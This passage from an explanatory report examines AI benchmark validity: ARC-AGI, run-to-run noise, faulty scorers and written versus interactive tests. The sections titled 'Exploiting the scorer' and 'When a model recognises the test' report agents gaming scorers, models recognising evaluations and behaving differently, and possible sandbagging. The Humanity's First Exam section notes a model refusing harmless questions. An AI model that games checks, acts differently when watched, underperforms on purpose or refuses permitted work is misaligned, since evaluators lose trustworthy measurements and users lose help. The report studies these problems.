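Mondorf and colleagues also found evidence in the models' favour when they examined how Qwen3.5-27B represented each puzzle internally after reading its examples. In 73% of comparisons, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar representations than puzzles that required different operations. Chance would give 50%. The figure was still 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore seems to form some general representation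 of an operation, although the study doesn't show that it uses this representation to find the answer.

None of these studies includes the leading models of December 2026. Those models may use unintended rules less often, but their higher scores on output grids can't show whether they do.

### What the remedies can't exclude

A hidden test set stops a model from recalling answers while the set stays hidden. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, though, developers can still train the model on similar tasks. A hidden set also can't reveal when a model reaches the right output through an unintended rule. Secrecy also makes results harder to study. For *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public games, so outside researchers can't check how a model solved the hidden ones.

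ARC Prize aims to release a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year, which gives companies less time to prepare. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that several later commercial models lost 40% to 63% of their score between the two versions, and that competition winners lost 70% to 77%.

Those drops don't prove that the models had overfitted to the first version, because the second was harder. According to the same survey, the average number of steps in a rule rose from 1.3 to 2.7, and the average person's accuracy fell from 76% to 60%, a loss of about a fifth. The models' accuracy fell far more, but they may have been worse at rules with several steps. The protection was also short-lived, since the best models were doing well on ARC-AGI-2 within a year of its release.

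Altering a task can show whether a skill survives a change that shouldn't matter, but the alteration may also make the task harder, as with the punctuation marks. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns that scores on regrouped, reformatted and computer-generated versions of ARC aren't directly comparable. A score that stays the same after an alteration isn't conclusive either, because many solvers train on rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzles.

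Some unintended rules also still work when the grid changes. In one ConceptARC task, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the colour whose cells were most thinly spread. This rule worked on the examples and would have worked on the task's other test inputs. Only a grid designed to break the rule would have exposed it, and the designer would have had to think of the rule first.

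ARC-AGI-3 uses newly invented games, so there are no old walkthroughs for models to learn from. Companies also have fewer examples to imitate, because it has far fewer public games than ARC-AGI-2 has public training tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says that the designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. But 25 public games may be enough to show a company what kind of practice games to generate. ARC Prize tries to discount gains from such practice but can't inspect a company's training data.

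In its analysis of GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score, ARC Prize doesn't say whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. Astra's notes suggest that it worked out the rules of each game as it played, rather than recalling them. But the notes can't show whether it had learned how to do this from thousands of similar games.

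## Chance, faulty scoring and models that recognise a test

Luck also affects a model's score. The model might have done better or worse if ARC Prize had built different games, and it may play the same game well in one run and badly in the next. Luck matters most when a benchmark has few tasks and costs too much to repeat, as many interactive tests do.

### A margin of error for 55 games

Suppose a model averages 60% on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. The precision of that average depends on how much the model's scores vary from game to game. ARC Prize doesn't publish individual scores for the hidden games, so assume a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible for a model that finishes many games and gets stuck early in others. The standard error of the average is then

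35 / √55 = 4.7 points

and the 95% confidence interval is 60 ± 1.96 × 4.7, or about 51% to 69%. This is an estimate of how the model would do on other games of the same kind. With 220 games, the interval would be half as wide.

Two models that play the same games share some of this luck, because a set of easy games helps both. If the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 25 points from game to game, the gap between their averages has a margin of error of 6.6 points. On that assumption, Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness is probably not due to luck alone, but a three-point lead could easily be.

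Scores near 100% vary less, but the gaps between models are also smaller there. Each game is worth 1.8 points, so the gap between the best official scores of Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon is about a seventh of one game.

A model that misunderstands a game tends to fail all of the game's later levels, so treating each level as separate evidence would make the margin of error look too small. Treating repeated attempts at one question as separate evidence causes a similar problem. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, cites Miller's finding that allowing for such repetition can more than triple the standard error.

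### One run or many

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. GPT-6 Astra's results with the Provider Adapter give a rough idea of the noise. With reasoning switched on, its scores at the five effort settings were within two points of each other. High effort beat maximum effort for no obvious reason, so much of this variation is probably chance. Quoting only the 99.9% score slightly overstates the model's performance, because it is the best of several runs.

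Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much chance affects agents' benchmark scores. They tested three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in real software. They ran each of 12 set-ups ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should make them always choose the most probable next token, didn't remove the variation.

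Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text, and small differences could grow. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, then one began "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task. A short written answer has fewer later steps for such a difference to affect.

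Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median noise in their experiment, researchers need about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement reliably and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Nine runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, would cost about $156,000.

Nine runs might not be enough for ARC-AGI-3, which has far fewer tasks. If each of its 55 games were as unpredictable as a SWE-bench task, detecting a two-point difference would take about 80 runs. That is probably an overestimate, because partial credit makes scores vary less than pass-or-fail grading does. Scores can also vary very little near the top of the scale, where Prime Intellect's three runs on the public games came within half a point of each other. But for models with middling scores, a single run isn't enough to establish a difference of a few points.

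### At least one success, or success every time

A model's average score can stay nearly the same across runs while its results on individual tasks change. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, the overall scores from five runs of the same model had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Yet 16 of the 32 test cases had mixed results, with the model passing them in some runs and failing them in others.

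Two measures bring out this difference. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent try, then over *k* tries

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

P(success every time) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

A model with a 90% chance of success on each try is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding every time. Researchers usually call the first measure "pass@k" and the second "pass^k".

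ARC-AGI-2 uses a version of the first measure by giving solvers two attempts at each grid. Reporting the best of five NetHack games is another version. The first measure is reasonable if a reliable check can pick out the successful attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics. If nobody checks the work, it matters more that the model succeeds every time.

A model that averages 90% can also succeed every time on 90% of tasks, if it always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and one in which every task is equally hard. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try, 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%.

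### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter measure to questions that are meant to be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times, then estimated how often each model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times out of four, which takes 16 correct answers.

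| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

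The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on all 16 tries. Small differences between models also grew. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

A model can score low on the strictest measure even if it is predictable, because it may fail the same questions consistently. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because most of its errors were on a few questions it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly, and the rest from questions it sometimes answered correctly.

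Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they get at least one of the 16 answers right in almost every family. This conclusion is too generous, since a model could meet that standard while always failing three of the four questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, which suggests that some of the weakness is a real lack of ability.

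The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so the 86% also doesn't estimate how models do on everyday questions. People found some of the questions hard too, correctly answering the original question in each family 90.8% of the time on a single try, less often than the best models. The study didn't measure people's consistency.

All of these are single questions, with no tools or environment, so the results don't show how often an agent would notice and correct a similar mistake in a long game.

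### Tests that credit the wrong thing

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the scoring is faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks, along with faults that others had reported. From these they drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts:

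- **Task validity.** An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability that the task is meant to test. Shortcuts and impossible tasks both violate this.
- **Outcome validity.** The scorer should report success only when the agent has completed the task.
- **Reporting.** The benchmark's makers should disclose its weaknesses, give measures of uncertainty and include simple baselines, such as an agent that does nothing.

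They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | serve customers | credit for doing nothing | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | write programs for graphics chips | tests that covered too few kinds of input | 31 points too high |
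| WebArena | use websites | loose answer matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | operate a computer | websites that had changed since release | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench fault arose from requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scorer checked that the booking records hadn't changed, so an agent that returned an empty reply passed. That agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

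The 38 points are what a useless agent could earn, so they don't show that real agents' scores were too high by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are more worrying in this respect, because they come from AI-written programs and from a leading agent's results.

### Audits in 2026

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults, such as contradictory instructions or a wrong answer key, in 25.7% of the tasks. People checked 56 of the reported major faults and fully agreed with 73% of them, and at least partly agreed with 91%. The true rate may therefore be somewhat lower, unless the audit also missed many faults.

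Interactive tests were not more faulty than other tests overall. The audit found major faults in 20.6% of tasks for agents, 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 41.5% of medical ones. These figures are based only on the task files. The audit found more major faults on benchmarks where records of agents' attempts were also available, so the 20.6% may be too low.

The kinds of fault differed more clearly. In mathematics and science, most major faults were in the instructions, and there were almost no faults in the environment. A written question doesn't need a working website or the right version of a program. But a medical question can have a disputed answer, whereas a game program can usually determine whether a player has won.

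*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Terminal-Bench 2.0 in detail. This benchmark has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Its makers had used human reviewers and AI to check it before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found 28 tasks that needed repair. In 57% of these, the scorer did not match the instructions. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package, and in 29% the agent had too little time, memory or disk space. Some tasks had more than one of these faults.

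The researchers then ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores moved by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places, though the overall order stayed much the same. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained far more than the typical agent, while the two weakest agents lost points. Most of the faulty tasks were hard, so repairing them mainly helped agents that could solve hard tasks. On five tasks, the success rate rose from 15% or less to over 50%, because the old scorer had rejected valid solutions.

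Even a task without faults can give a misleading result if the time limit is too short. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired benchmark ran out of time. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in one harness than in a faster one, but most of that gap disappeared when both had much more time.

ARC-AGI-3 avoids many of these faults. Its games don't depend on outside websites, at least two people have completed each one, and luck helps far less than on a multiple-choice test.

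### Exploiting the scorer

A scorer usually checks a sign of success, such as whether a program passes its tests, and an agent can sometimes produce that sign without doing the work. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, didn't fully separate agents from the grading material, so an agent could have scored 100% without completing any job. They also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and removed an overestimate of 33 points.

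This problem is generally worse in interactive tests. A model that answers a written question can influence the scorer only through its answer, for example by misleading an AI judge. An agent may also be able to change files, run programs or reach the internet, so it has many more ways to find a weakness. It can also try again if its first attempt fails, as Prime Intellect's agent did when it learned to cheat more efficiently in Factorio.

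An exploit appears in the results as a success, so checking only for tasks that agents fail unfairly would miss it. Some of Terminal-Bench's repairs therefore made tasks stricter and lowered agents' success rates.

A model that knows it is being tested can also find exploits more easily. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), while taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was being evaluated on that benchmark. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's March 2026 report on the incident when discussing models that cheat by exploiting their knowledge that they are being tested.

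### When a model recognises the test

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary chats and coding sessions, then asked each model questions such as whether a conversation served a practical need or was meant to assess the model. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

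The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest, so the stronger models released since may score higher. Interactive tests may also be easier to recognise. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which the best score was 0.83 overall but 0.95 for agentic transcripts. An agent sees far more of its surroundings than a model that answers one question, and an invented company or an oddly convenient file can reveal that it is being tested.

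These experiments show what models can recognise when asked directly, but not how often they consider unprompted whether they are in a test, or whether doing so changes their behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), leading models only rarely wrote that they might be in a test. This is a lower limit on how often they suspected one, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

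The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. The same paper describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that models often behave more safely when they say they are being tested, but cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such statements had little effect on open models' answers. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model may still suspect a test after the statement is removed.

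*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (roughly, whether it reliably acts as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Recognition probably matters less for a test of ability like ARC-AGI-3. Its prompt already describes the task as a game the model should try to win, and a model that recognises the benchmark has no obvious reason to play badly. It could still underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and a single low score wouldn't show whether it had. The problem is harder to avoid in simulations like Vending-Bench, where the score also depends on how honestly or cautiously a model behaves. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected it was being tested there, so its caution may not carry over to a real business.

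## Written questions and interactive tests compared

Paglieri and colleagues tested whether models played NetHack badly because they lacked the necessary knowledge or because they failed to use it. They asked seven models five written questions, such as whether eating rotten food has consequences and what happens if a player climbs the stairs on the first level (the game ends at once). They graded the answers by hand, then checked whether each model avoided the corresponding mistakes when it played.

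All seven models recognised, at least in part, that a player should avoid rotten food, but five failed to avoid it. When asked about the stairs, only three models realised that climbing them was a bad idea, and two of those three left the dungeon anyway. The other four, which didn't know this, also left. A game score alone can't distinguish a model that lacks the relevant knowledge from one that fails to act on it.

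Five questions are too few to measure the size of the gap, and some of the situations never came up in play. The questions also give hints, because asking about the consequences of eating rotten food suggests that there are some. During a game, the model has to recognize the danger without such a hint. Reminders didn't always help, though, since models died from overeating even when the prompt advised against it.

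### The same tasks in both formats

The best recent comparison comes from *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI assistants for smart glasses. It simulates a person doing household and workplace tasks while a model gives advice based on what the person sees. It also turns each of the 120 tasks into a single written question about recorded images. Eight models took both versions, and the table averages their published results.

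| Type of task | What the written version asks | Written | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which choice is right? | 65% | 61% |
| Prevention | Should the assistant interrupt, and why? | 68% | 28% |
| Accessibility | What should a blind user do next? | 53% | 31% |
| Planning | What is the full plan? | 48% | 19% |
| Finding | Where is the object? | 47% | 26% |
| Guidance | What should the user do next? | 44% | 13% |
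| All tasks | | 54% | 30% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best model in both formats, with 62% on the written version and 42% live. Scores on Decision tasks hardly differed between the formats, probably because most of the task depends on a single judgement. Scores on Prevention tasks differed most. In one of these tasks, a user is about to put dough in the oven without scoring it first. In the written version, the recording stops at that moment and the model has to say whether to interrupt, so it knows when to look for a problem. In the live version, it has to notice the moment itself. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75% on the written Prevention questions and 15% live.

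The live version also tests more, since a model passes only if the whole task ends correctly, while the written question usually covers one part of it. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, simulated the user and could have misunderstood some of the advice. This probably wasn't the main problem, because the same simulated user completed every task when an ideal assistant guided it.

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap in simulated office work. In the written version of 100 cases, a model saw all the evidence and judged whether a proposed action, such as refunding a duplicate charge, was allowed. In the interactive version, it had to find the evidence, work out the action and carry it out. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 95% on the written version and 52% on the interactive one. GLM-5.2 fell from 97% to 28% in one harness and from 99% to 33% in another.

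Much of that drop may come from stricter scoring. An agent fails the interactive case if it refunds the right charge without first checking that the charge is a duplicate. Requiring that check is sensible for a business, but the written version has no equivalent.

A second experiment removed this difference. Both versions now included a proposed action, and the researchers scored only whether the model correctly chose to allow it, block it or wait for more evidence. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 100% on the written version and 95% on the interactive one, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 99% and 94%. In one harness, GLM-5.2 scored 10 points higher on the interactive version, and 23 of its 99 written answers were invalid.

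For the two strongest models, looking up evidence about an action someone else has proposed is only slightly harder than judging the action in a written question. The same two set-ups completed only 60% and 53% of a larger set of single-action cases when they had to choose and carry out the action themselves under the strict rules.

### Do models know better than they act?

These comparisons change several things at once, so they can't show how often a model has the right information and still acts wrongly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this more directly in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They collected 19,663 situations from games, customer service and other tasks. For each one, they asked a model factual questions, such as whether its last action had worked, and separately asked it to choose the next action from a list.

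Most of the 18 systems were fast models that pick an option without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, served as a reference. It answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of situations and chose the right action in 88%. When it chose the wrong action, it still answered all the factual questions correctly 85% of the time.

The 85% is high mainly because GPT-6.1 rarely got a fact wrong, so it is weaker evidence of a knowing-doing gap than it seems. The model chose wrongly in 30% of the situations where it had made a factual mistake and in about 10% of the others. Many of the choices marked wrong despite correct factual answers weren't real errors. In the three simulated games, where the researchers calculated the best moves exactly, between 34% and 96% of these choices, depending on the game, were as good as the official answer.

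They also built 1,200 situations in which a few facts and an ordered list of rules fully determined the right action. GPT-6.1 always chose the right action when given only the facts and rules, and did so 93% of the time when it had to extract the facts from a history of events. It had answered the questions about all the relevant facts correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors, or about 2% of all situations.

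JEV, one of the fast systems, did worse. It answered nearly all the factual questions correctly and made every choice correctly when given only the facts and rules, but it scored 79% when it had to work from the history. Adding a list of the relevant facts to the history raised this to 97%. In this experiment, the gap between answering factual questions and making choices based on the history was much larger for a system that doesn't reason before it answers.

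*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on navigating a grid with a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. The paper's measure of the mismatch between the model's apparent beliefs and its actions fell by about 40% after the model reasoned. The size of this improvement is uncertain, because the measure depends on an estimate of the model's preferences that predicted only 29% of its actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing.

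### What a written question removes

A written question usually supplies the relevant information. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) measured how much this helps in medicine. Ten models diagnosed 1,000 cases, once with all the facts and once by questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests for up to 16 turns. Success fell by about 20% on average when the models had to gather the facts themselves. GPT-5-mini beat DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.6 when given all the facts, but when it had to ask, it uncovered less of the relevant information and did worse than both. Choosing among these three models by the written test would therefore have meant picking the wrong one for taking a patient's history.

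A written question also gives the model a specific problem to work on. Li and colleagues tested JEV in 644 situations from a household game. Giving it useful facts, such as where it had last seen the objects it needed, raised its accuracy by about 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, raised it by 16. JEV's main difficulty was deciding what to do next, and a question that states the sub-goal would hide that difficulty.

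A written question ends when the model answers, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the job is finished. In interactive tests, agents sometimes stop too early or act without decisive evidence. Some of Lin and colleagues' cases required agents to investigate fully and then do nothing. Agents stopped before completing the investigation in 22% to 63% of these cases, depending on the model and harness. In another experiment, the researchers made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases, and three agents still took the action about half the time.

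Finally, a written question spares the model the consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors at different steps are unrelated. The chance of at least one error in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634

or about 63%. Small differences in accuracy therefore matter a great deal in long tasks. At 99% per step, an agent has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without an error. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of getting through 138. A short written test would hardly distinguish these two agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this point to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

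The calculation treats errors as unrelated, which can make it too optimistic. In experiments that gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, the same paper found that accuracy per step fell as a task went on. Models became more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in their context. Reasoning before each answer reduced this effect.

But 63% is the chance of making at least one error, not of failing the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline and describes a model in which an agent can repair an error before it causes lasting failure. Suppose that at each step after an error, an agent has a 45% chance of repairing it and a 5% chance of failing permanently. About one error in ten then ends in failure, and the chance of failure over 100 steps is roughly 10%.

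Agents repair many of their errors. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined agents that work by typing commands into a computer. In about 40% of their successful runs, the agent made an error and then fixed it. All of these runs would have failed a test that required every step to be right.

How often agents recover from a mistake depends heavily on the kind of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents recovered from their first mistake about 76% of the time in software engineering, but only 16% to 18% of the time when using ordinary computer programs. Within each kind of work, agents that noticed the mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. One possible reason for the gap between the two kinds of work is that programmers can usually rerun a test and undo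 an edit, while it is harder to take back an email or find out which of several files a program has changed.

Agents have the most trouble repairing errors that produce no warning. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered when the software reported an error but often left out necessary steps when nothing prompted them. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of work across several computer programs, bad decisions typically went unnoticed for 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then recovered in 22% and 24% of cases. These figures are lower than an agent's normal recovery rate because each agent started from a point in a run it had already failed.

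Wang and colleagues also found that models succeeded less often on longer tasks in their smart-glasses test. After adjusting for task type, they estimate that the success rate was 43 points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest. Longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways, such as involving more objects, so accumulated errors might explain only part of the drop.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

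Written tests also have weaknesses, and interactive tests share many of them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then checked the remaining 522 papers, kept 445, and answered a set of questions about each.

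Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area:

- **Definitions.** About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were open to dispute.
- **Tasks.** Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27% chose at least some tasks because they were readily available.
- **Statistics.** Only 16% gave margins of error or used statistical tests to compare models.
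- **Evidence of validity.** About 53% gave any argument or evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

The reviewers had to make many judgement calls. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so its percentages may not apply to the tests that now get the most attention.

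Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability being tested, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. The table uses six of these eight recommendations as questions about GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the review discusses in detail, and two versions of ARC-AGI.

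| Question | GSM8K (written) | ARC-AGI-2 (grids) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ability clearly defined? | Yes for school mathematics, less so for "reasoning" | Yes, as finding a rule from a few examples | Yes, but one score combines four abilities |
| What else affects the score? | Reading comprehension and arithmetic | Reasoning effort and added software | Mainly the harness |
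| Do the tasks represent the ability? | Fairly well, since writers worked from varied prompts | Many kinds of rule, but only in grids | Many kinds of game, but all with fixed goals and predictable effects |
| Could models have practised? | Probably, since scores fall on new, similar questions | Yes, on lookalike puzzles | Yes, on lookalike games |
| How does it handle chance? | Several runs, with standard deviations | Usually one run | One run |
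| Has anyone analysed the errors? | Only later researchers | Outside researchers, mainly on similar puzzles | ARC Prize, for a few models on public games |

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but a high score does not prove that a model can reason logically in general. ARC-AGI-3 tests more of what an agent has to do, but its scores depend on the harness, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two official harnesses shows. Designers of agentic benchmarks can't avoid this problem completely, because a model needs some harness to act.

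All three tests used new tasks, so reused data isn't a concern. But improving the tasks can't settle whether a score on grids or games reflects a model's ability to do useful work.

### What written tests do well

The most obvious advantage of written tests is that they are cheap. Li and colleagues spent $642 to run GPT-6.1 on all 65,228 items in their benchmark, while one run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $17,000. So researchers can afford to repeat written tests far more often than long interactive games.

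Written tests can also cover many subjects. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) cites MMLU, which tests knowledge and reasoning across academic and professional fields, and describes such benchmarks as standardised, repeatable and easy to compare. BALROG's six games took much more software to build and do not test knowledge of law or medicine.

Some of these advantages come from having a fixed set of tasks, which an interactive test can also have. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 50 fixed web-development tasks in which an agent revises its work after feedback. All models start from the same conditions, though their later steps differ.

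A written test also leaves fewer choices to the people running it, who don't have to decide how much of a game's history to keep or how to handle an illegal move. The score is therefore easier to attribute to the model, which makes it more useful for explaining failures in interactive tests, as with the NetHack questionnaire.

### FrontierMath

Written tests can be extremely difficult. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, for example, has four tiers of original mathematics problems. The first three tiers contain 300 research-level problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). The fourth tier is even harder and originally had 50 problems.

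When the fourth tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Astra had also solved the last problem in the tier that was still unsolved by AI.

The revision followed an audit of the whole benchmark. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the original problems, and that 338 remained after corrections. Scores rose but rankings stayed broadly the same, so the faulty problems had mostly made all models look weaker than they were. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see part of it that other companies can't, which makes its models' scores harder to compare with those of other companies' models.

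Models taking FrontierMath can run short Python programs before they submit an answer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so the test isn't purely text-based. OpenAI has reported different FrontierMath scores from Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different set of problems. Scores on a written test can therefore depend on the set-up, although usually much less than scores on a long game do.

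Success on these problems is good evidence that a model can carry out a long chain of reasoning and correct its own mistakes. If every small mistake ruined the solution, a model would be unlikely to solve problems that take experts days. The high scores therefore count against the simplest version of the argument about accumulating errors, at least when a model can check its work in writing or with a short program.

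Written questions leave most of autonomous work untested. Someone else has chosen each problem, stated it precisely and made sure a computer can check the answer. The model doesn't need to ask anyone for missing information, a failed attempt doesn't change the problem, and the task ends when the model submits an answer. A model working on a company's software might have to find out what the users want, avoid damaging files that other people need, and decide when the work is good enough to hand over.

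## Whether scores predict autonomous work

If skill at games carries over to autonomous work, models with higher game scores should also do better at long, real tasks. But these models usually do better on written tests too, so a game benchmark adds information only if, among models that are equally good at written tests, those with higher game scores also do better at the tasks.

Partial correlation measures this. An ordinary correlation, *r*, is 0 when two scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. If *x* is a model's game score, *y* its success at real work and *z* its score on written tests, the correlation between games and work after allowing for written tests is

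r<sub>xy·z</sub> = (r<sub>xy</sub> − r<sub>xz</sub> r<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>xz</sub><sup>2</sup>)(1 − r<sub>yz</sub><sup>2</sup>))

Suppose game scores correlate with work at 0.85, and written scores correlate with both at 0.90. The partial correlation between game scores and work, controlling for written scores, is then (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0.21, so most of the 0.85 reflects something that written tests already measure. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.27 to 0.61. Distinguishing 0.21 from zero would take about 90 models.

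### Correlations between benchmarks

The available studies compare benchmarks with each other and don't test whether scores predict autonomous work. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models (its notes on method give the number as 15). The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, though, so individual correlations could be far off.

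Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, so it works as a measure of general ability. BALROG had a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.30 of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult written science questions. In these data, BALROG's games therefore measure at least partly the same thing as written tests.

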